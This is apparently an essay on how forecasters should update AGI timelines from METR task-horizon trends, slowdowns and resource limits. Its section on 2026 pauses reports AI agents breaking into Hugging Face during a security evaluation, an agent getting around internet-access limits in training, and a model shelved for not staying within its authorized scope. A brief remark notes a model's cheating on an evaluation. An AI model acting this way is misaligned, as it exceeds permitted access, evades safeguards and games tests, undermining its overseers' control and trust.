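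METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This is more direct evidence that agents speed up research, but it is hard to weigh. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it. The index behind the estimate also covers only easily checked tasks.

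### AGI that covers nearly every desk job

The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI arrives only when AI meets that standard in the last of them. Suppose there are 20 groups of occupations, and in a given year AI has a 95% chance of meeting the standard in each. If the groups were independent, the chance of meeting it in all 20 would be only 36%. The actual chance would be higher, because the same general model would work in all the groups, but a single occupation could still delay AGI for years.

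Definitions can shift forecast dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labor only by 2116. That gap is much too large to apply to the panel, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, while the panel's AGI only has to be for sale at a limited price. The Forecasting Research Institute also fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so professionals who improve by using AI do not raise it.

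The demanding definition of AGI makes long software horizons more compatible with late AGI, since agents could master software many years before they master the last occupation. In the first example, a forecaster might raise the chance of an unbroken trend under late AGI from 30% to 50% for this reason. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 2.7 to 1.6, and a perfectly measured pass would raise a 25% forecast to 35%. Generalists who give this reason should also forecast an easier milestone, such as the automated coder. An unbroken trend should move that forecast more than their AGI forecast. If it doesn't, the definition of AGI can't be the reason their AGI forecast moves so little.

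### Equal steps in hours and equal steps in ability

Doubling the task horizon from one hour to two may not be the same gain in ability as doubling it from one week to two. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature.

Treating ability as proportional to the length of a model's task horizon leads to an odd conclusion. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

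He finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of METR's tasks a model completes. The horizon doubles with about every six percentage points added to that share. At four months per doubling, exponential growth in the horizon therefore corresponds to a steady gain of about 18 points a year in the share of tasks completed.

Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. He might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more able. On this view, steady progress in AI would look exponential when measured in human hours.

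The argument that the chart lacks equal units is convincing against anyone who uses the chart to measure how far away AGI is, for instance by saying that it is six doublings away. It counts equally against a generalist who says that AGI must still be far off, because without equal units nobody can tell from the chart whether the remaining distance is short or long.

Bayes' rule doesn't require a measure with equal units. Forecasters only need to estimate how probable an observable event, such as "at least 40 hours on a named suite", is under each hypothesis. Someone who thinks horizons are almost no evidence of ability would give similar probabilities under both hypotheses, so their likelihood ratio would be near one. But Lewis accepts that higher scores usually indicate better models, and better models are more likely if AGI is a few years away.

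### What a late date must assume after work-month tasks

On the four-month path, the 80% horizon reaches one work-month in March 2028. Sarma and colleagues propose revising the assumptions behind later AGI dates at a similar point, once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

A generalist who still expected AGI in 2047, the superforecasters' median, would then have to explain a 19-year gap between work-month agents and AGI. The time needed to reach longer horizons can account for only a few of those years. Going from a work-month to a work-year takes 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the four-month rate. Even if growth slowed in March 2028 to one doubling a year, agents would reach a work-year in autumn 2031, leaving more than 15 years unexplained.

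The panel's spring forecasts already contained a gap of this size. The median superforecaster expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2028 and AGI 19 years later. A forecaster who moves the eight-hour milestone to late 2026 but keeps the gap fixed would bring AGI forward by a year or two. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) says the same chart suggests a median of about three years to AGI, although it expects growth to slow. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the length of the gap, so a generalist should explain what accounts for the years between the two milestones.

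Messy work could fill it only if agents improve much more slowly there, since even a constant hundredfold gap adds only about two years. Suppose AGI requires an 80% horizon of one work-year on real tasks, starting from the 16 minutes that Naam estimates for OpenAI in October 2026. That takes nearly 13 doublings:

| Doubling time on real work | Date of a one-work-year horizon at 80% |
|---|---|
| 4 months | early 2031 |
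| 7 months | spring 2034 |
| 12 months | autumn 2039 |
| 19 months | early 2047 |

The last row uses the most pessimistic growth rate derived from OpenAI's data and happens to match the superforecasters' median. This is the best numerical case for a late date, but it is fragile because a different fit to the same data gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Another year or two of comparable results from OpenAI should show which fit is more accurate.

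A generalist may instead believe that present methods lack something essential. Some researchers expect AGI to need new architectures (basic designs for AI models). Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which current systems also can't invent those architectures. Agents could then do months of programming without bringing AGI much closer, and the gap between such agents and AGI could last for decades. On this view, models should keep failing at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of inference even after much larger training runs. If they start to succeed, the generalist should give up this view.

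Limits on resources are another possible cause. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Governments or companies might also hold development back. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Both causes would normally also slow the horizon trend. Each checkpoint met on time shows that they haven't had much effect yet, though they could later.

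Asking forecasters for causes also makes it harder for them to push a date back out of habit. Sarma and colleagues report an analysis of limited data on past predictions, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. In 2026, the superforecasters' median was 21 years away and the experts' was 24, which fits that pattern but may be a coincidence. The panel's spring survey also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, so the institute could ask panelists to attach a checkpoint to each factor.

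### Counting one trend only once

A forecaster who sees three checkpoints met in a row might apply the ratio of 2.7 three times. That would raise 25% to 86%, which is far too much, because all three results largely reveal the same fact about how fast horizons are growing. For two results, the correct rule is

$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid E_1,H),$$

where *H* is either hypothesis about AGI. The second factor is the chance of meeting the second checkpoint when the first has already been met. Once the trend has lasted another year, it is fairly likely to continue whether AGI is early or late, so the two hypotheses give more similar answers. The table ignores measurement error and doubt about messy work.

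| Checkpoints met | Same ratio each time | Chances given the earlier results (early, late) | Belief with those chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 80%, 30% | 47% |
| Two | 70% | 90%, 75% | 52% |
| Three | 86% | 90%, 80% | 55% |

If the doubling time never changes, further checkpoints only measure it more precisely, and the belief never passes 47%. A later checkpoint can still be important if it tests a specific prediction. A generalist who expects growth to stall in 2028 because training data run out should give the 2028 checkpoint a low chance of being met, and revise a good deal if a model meets it.

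Models tested on the same suite also share any errors in its human completion times. The 50% and 80% horizons come from one fitted curve, so they count as one result.

Different measures may share an error. Both METR's chart and Epoch's index show faster progress from 2024. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may come partly from the tests changing from simple questions to multistep problems, which distinguish better between strong models, though he considers this far from proven. Until someone settles it, a forecaster should not treat the two accelerations as independent confirmation.

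Generalists can easily count the same evidence twice when they update on other people's forecasts. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved AGI earlier, while only one person, Benjamin Todd, did so in 2025. Many of these forecasters were probably reacting to the same models and charts. A generalist who has already counted a horizon result should give extra weight to insiders' reactions only where those reactions reflect information or arguments the generalist doesn't have.

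The simplest safeguard is to forecast the checkpoints as a sequence. Before the first result, the forecaster writes down two probabilities for each later checkpoint, one assuming early AGI and one assuming late AGI. Both also assume that models met the earlier checkpoints. When a result arrives, the forecaster updates using only the two probabilities for that checkpoint.

### Small, moderate and large moves

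In the table below, a move is small if the likelihood ratio is under 1.5, moderate if between 1.5 and 3, and large if above 3. Someone starting at 25% would end below 33% after a small move, between 33% and 50% after a moderate one, and above 50% after a large one.

Each percentage for tidy software tasks is a total that starts from 25% and includes both allowances, so the percentages should not be added together. The grades for real work and for other occupations are judgments, because there is no long record from which to calculate them. The last result would answer most of the generalists' objections. A forecaster might give it a 60% chance if AGI is early and a 10% chance if it is late, and that six-to-one ratio would raise their probability of early AGI from 25% to 67%.

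| Result | Success rate | Kind of task | Move from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50% horizon keeps growing while the 80% horizon stalls | 50% only | Tidy software tasks | None or small |
| Two work-weeks by the end of 2026 | 50% | Tidy software tasks | Small |
| Eight hours by the end of 2026 | 80% | Tidy software tasks | Small, to 28% |
| One work-week by the end of 2027 | 80% | Tidy software tasks | Small, to 31% |
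| One work-month by the end of 2028 | 80% | Tidy software tasks | Moderate, to 34% |
| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027, with the mix of work held fixed | About 80% | Real research work at one company | Moderate |
| One work-week by the end of 2028 | 80% | Tidy tasks from many desk occupations | Moderate |
| Eight hours by the end of 2028 | 80% | Messy work in many desk occupations | Large, to about 67% |

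## How far a slowdown should move insiders

A reasonable rule is to declare a slowdown if the best horizon on one task suite grows less than eightfold over 18 months in which at least two companies release a combined four or more flagship models. Whether a slowdown should change an insider's AGI date depends on its cause. It would count against short timelines if it came from a limit on computing power or spending, or from a class of long tasks that agents fail however much is spent, but not if the suite had run out of hard enough tasks or a company had withheld a model. Even a real slowdown, to doubling every seven or twelve months, delays a work-year horizon by only two to five years, so it would still arrive well before the generalists' dates.

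### A rule for declaring a slowdown

Eightfold growth in 18 months means doubling every six months. Over the same period, a horizon would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, about sixfold if every seven months, and less than threefold if every twelve months.

The table shows how often the six-month line would lead to a declaration over different periods, assuming a standard error of one doubling in the measured growth. That is roughly as large as the error in a single horizon, because models tested on the same tasks share much of their error.

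| Period | Declare a slowdown if growth is below | False alarms if doubling still takes 4 months | Slowdowns caught at 7 months | Slowdowns caught at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 31% | 56% | 69% |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 16% | 61% | 84% |
| 18 months | 8-fold | 7% | 67% | 93% |
| 24 months | 16-fold | 2% | 72% | 98% |

A seven-month doubling time is hard to detect even over two years because it is so close to the threshold. A stricter threshold would detect more mild slowdowns but also produce more false alarms. Eighteen months is a fair compromise, and growth below fourfold after twelve months can serve as an early warning. If METR's November 2026 update is the baseline, the early warning could come in November 2027 and the declaration of a slowdown in May 2028.

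The 80% horizon shows why six months is too short to judge a slowdown. It grew by only a third in the seven months between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* concluded that the horizon had returned to its earlier, slower slope because reinforcement learning was using a significant share of computing power. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was still on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview then brought growth over the year from o3 to about ninefold, far above the twelve-month line.

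The rule uses the growth rate because single horizons are much less reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

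The rule counts flagship models whether or not they set records, because a real stall would produce few records. It requires four models so that the result doesn't rest on one failed training run or on one model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon depended on how METR scored its cheating.

### Four causes and their signs

| Cause | Signs | Counts against early AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| The task suite has run out | Models pass nearly all the longest tasks, and broader measures keep rising | No |
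| Companies pause training or withhold models | Releases become rarer while internal scores keep rising, and the next public model jumps back towards the old path | No, unless the reason is technical |
| Growth in computing power, reinforcement learning or spending per task has reached a limit | Progress slows at every company, on internal models too, or costs rise relative to human labor | Yes |
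| Agents fail on long tasks whatever is spent | Bigger budgets and repeated attempts stop helping, while results on shorter tasks keep improving | Yes |

By February 2026, TH1.1 had almost run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, but doubted that her colleagues could build tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

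Even a suite with longer tasks could show a false stall if difficulty rises steeply for tasks longer than about 30 hours, a possibility that Nguyen and Fithian leave open. If Epoch's index keeps rising by about 14 points a year while the horizon stalls, the task suite is a more likely cause than a real slowdown.

Testing whether agents fail regardless of spending requires varying the spending. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR had already noticed agents solving simple, cheap tasks faster than people but falling behind as budgets grew.

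On the NanoGPT speedrun, the expenditure horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. The competition's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. The best result came from newer models, so the limit was still rising. If several more generations of models stayed near $3,300 while their horizons on ordinary tasks kept growing, that would be good evidence that there is a kind of long work agents can't do, however much is spent on them.

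### The pauses of 2026

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

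A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

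A two-week pause delays the trend by only about a tenth of a doubling, which no checkpoint could detect. Withholding a model can affect the public trend much more, because a shelved model adds nothing to METR's chart even though its developer can learn from it and build on it. By November, OpenAI's researchers were describing the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

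According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's strongest unreleased model claimed about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Informal polls like these are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to infer that progress inside the company has stalled when its public releases slow down.

If public models always trail internal ones by the same number of months, the public doubling time is correct and only the dates are late. If the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is. With a four-month doubling time, an extra three months of delay makes the best public horizon 40% shorter than it would otherwise be. If the delay grew by six months over an 18-month window, the public would see only 12 months of progress, or eightfold growth. That is exactly the threshold for a slowdown, even though progress inside the companies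 had not slowed.

Insiders could explain away any missed checkpoint by pointing to withheld models. It would be fair to accept that explanation only if an outside evaluator has seen those models' results, as METR did at Anthropic, or if the company releases an equally capable model within six months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than predicting how much companies or governments will slow it. It admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, since some of its forecasters had assumed no deliberate slowdown while its supplementary materials implied the opposite. Under the new assumption, a six-month pause leaves the forecast unchanged but moves the expected calendar date back by about six months. Insiders who forecast this way should publish both the conditional date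 and the expected calendar date, because a generalist's forecast includes pauses and regulation.

The reason for a pause also matters. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably do only what it was allowed to do, which is partly a technical failure. If more capable models keep failing in this way, companies may be unable to use them for unsupervised research, however well they score on benchmarks. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend, could plausibly become the bottleneck for an automated coder. Repeated failures of this kind should count against short timelines, unlike a pause to repair security.

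Safety work also takes up researchers' time. OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in time spent on safety and alignment between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved over from other work. The growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. Moving researchers to safety could slow capabilities progress for a while, but a company can move them back.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

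*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks will reach their ceilings without AGI, the fast growth is temporary, or AGI is on course for the late 2020s. The post's best guess is that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

The post argued that companies had made much of their progress by buying more chips, but that continuing at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, progress would depend on gradual gains in efficiency, and AGI could take many more years. The post also said the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would probably last no more than another year.

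If the doubling time returned to seven months, the gains already made would remain. Two years at the post's rate of 3.5 months per doubling produce about 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at seven months. Horizons would therefore stay about ten times longer than on the old trend, which puts them two years ahead of it.

One path on the post's chart returned to seven-month doubling by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened. The post's guess was that AI would need a horizon of about six months to double the pace of research inside companies. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic when public models were still far short of a six-month horizon. This is some evidence that AI's help with research could offset slower growth in computing power.

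According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs, so better results require more computation every time someone uses the model. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays the cost of running the model again for each task.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model, showing its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the larger gain would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

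Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning often come from longer outputs, but objects that the 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods can improve the returns. In another study, one method gave more than twice the slope of another, though at much smaller scale. Companies also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of their costs.

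Epoch also objects that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens (the small units of text that models produce) in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. At the tenfold rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be unreliable on other tasks.

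Other price data support both sides. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, but that the price of any given level of performance had fallen very fast.

To judge whether new abilities are affordable, it is more useful to compare an agent's cost with a person's on the longest tasks the agent can do than to look at falling prices for old abilities. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more computation partly because they do larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At that rate, a 12-hour task would cost about $36 with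 a model and $1,200 with a person paid $100 an hour.

At 3% of human cost, spending per task is not yet a serious limit. Even if that share doubled each time the horizon doubled, it would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, to reach human cost. A rising share would be a sign of Ord's limit well before the horizon's growth slowed.

Chip supply is a more immediate concern. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon, particularly for the long sessions that agents need, and expects it to raise the price of the most capable models. It also expects efficiency gains to let smaller models quickly match today's best. A shortage could therefore slow progress in the most capable models, which horizon checkpoints measure, while ordinary users continued to get better models.

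Ord gives another reason to expect slower growth. According to Rodriguez, Ord attributes part of Anthropic's recent acceleration to Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. He estimates that, excluding this jump, progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before, not twice as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. If Ord is right, the horizon could fall below the four-month path after 2026 without any new obstacle, because no second jump of that size would follow so soon.

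### What a slowdown costs on the insiders' own model

If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, Opus 4.6's 12 hours had to double about 7.4 times. When growth slows with *n* doublings left, from a doubling time of *D*₁ to *D*₂, the delay is

$$\text{delay} = n\,(D_2-D_1).$$

With no slowdown, the 50% horizon would keep doubling every four months and reach a work-year in July 2028, 7.4 doublings after February 2026. If the doubling time rose to seven months in February 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year 7.4 × 3, or about 22, months later. If it rose to twelve months, the delay would be 7.4 × 8 months, or nearly five years.

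| Growth slows in | Doublings left | Work-year horizon with doubling every 7 months | With doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 7.4 | May 2030 | June 2033 |
| January 2027 | 4.7 | September 2029 | September 2031 |
| January 2028 | 1.7 | December 2028 | September 2029 |

The later a slowdown begins, the less it should move the forecast. By January 2028, most of the doublings would already have happened, so even a slowdown to yearly doubling would add only 14 months to the forecast.

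The AI Futures Project found similarly small delays in August with a different method. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

The delays are longer if the requirement is a work-year at 80% success. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in May 2029 if it doubled every four months, in September 2031 if every seven, and in August 2035 if every twelve. An immediate slowdown from four months per doubling would therefore cause a delay of about two years and four months at seven months per doubling, or six years and three months at twelve.

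A lower requirement would shorten these timelines. Cotra argues that long projects usually break down into shorter pieces, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. If it did work, the requirement would be an 80% horizon of 80 hours, which would arrive around November 2027, January 2029 or the end of 2030 on the same three paths.

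None of these dates is close to 2047, the superforecasters' median for AGI. The 50% horizon would take until then to reach a work-year only if it doubled about once every three years, a fifth as fast as METR's average since 2019. A slowdown to yearly doubling would therefore refute a forecast of AGI in 2027, but it wouldn't support one in the late 2040s.

An insider would need further evidence to move that far, most importantly a growing gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Even then, a task horizon that started at the 16 minutes Naam estimates for OpenAI and doubled every year would explain a delay only until 2039. A later date would need other evidence. For example, models might make no progress on judgment tasks for several generations, or METR might repeat its assessment at Anthropic and find that AI's contribution to research had stopped growing. A late date would also make sense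 if computing power stopped growing before AI could do most research, because progress would then depend mainly on human researchers finding more efficient methods.

The AI Futures Project already gives coding uplift more weight than task horizons or company revenue. If horizon growth slowed while uplift kept growing, the project would have a consistent reason to move its dates only slightly, but it would lose that reason if uplift slowed too. Slower revenue growth alone would be weak evidence, because the forecasters already expect Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow.

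### Starting from a 70% belief in early AGI

Suppose an insider sees a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2033 and a 30% chance that it comes after 2040 or never. As in the generalist's first example, this ignores the years between. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts allow for a late date. Its model's estimate was a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, which Halstead lowered to 80% to account for factors the model omits.

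Before the 18 months begin, the insider writes down how likely each outcome is under both hypotheses. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column follows from Bayes' rule.

| Outcome after 18 months | Chance if AGI is early | Chance if AGI is late | Belief in early AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown declared | 75% | 50% | 78% |
| Declared: the suite ran out, or measurement error | 5% | 5% | 70% |
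| Declared: pauses or withheld models | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Declared: a limit on computing power or spending | 7% | 20% | 45% |
| Declared: agents fail on long tasks whatever is spent | 3% | 15% | 32% |
| Declared: cause unknown | 25% | 50% | 54% |

The row for an unknown cause combines the four causes. An insider who doesn't know the cause should fall from 70% to 54%, because the slowdown might be real. Staying at 70% would mean assuming that the suite or the pauses caused it. Finding the cause can then move the insider's estimate by more than 15 points in either direction, so it is worth paying for reruns of older models, tests at several budgets and outside access to unreleased models.

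The row for pauses applies to a forecast that assumes development goes as fast as it can. In a forecast of the actual date of AGI, the chance of a slowdown caused by pauses should be higher under late AGI, since a long pause is one way for AGI to come late. If the insider raised that chance from 10% to 15%, seeing such a slowdown would lower their belief to 61%.

One missed checkpoint is weaker evidence than a limit whose cause is known. Using the generalist's probabilities for the work-week checkpoint at the end of 2027, and allowing for measurement error, a miss would lower the insider's forecast from 70% to 47%. If there is also an even chance that benchmark tasks have no bearing on AGI, the forecast would fall only 12 points, to 58%. With both allowances, a pass would raise the generalist's forecast by only six points. The difference is mostly because a miss would be more surprising than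 a pass if AGI is early, so both camps should move further after a miss than after a pass.

An insider whose probability of AGI by the end of 2033 falls to 45% or 32% now thinks it less likely than not, so their published median should be later than 2033. An insider who still gave 2029 would have to say which probability in the table was wrong.
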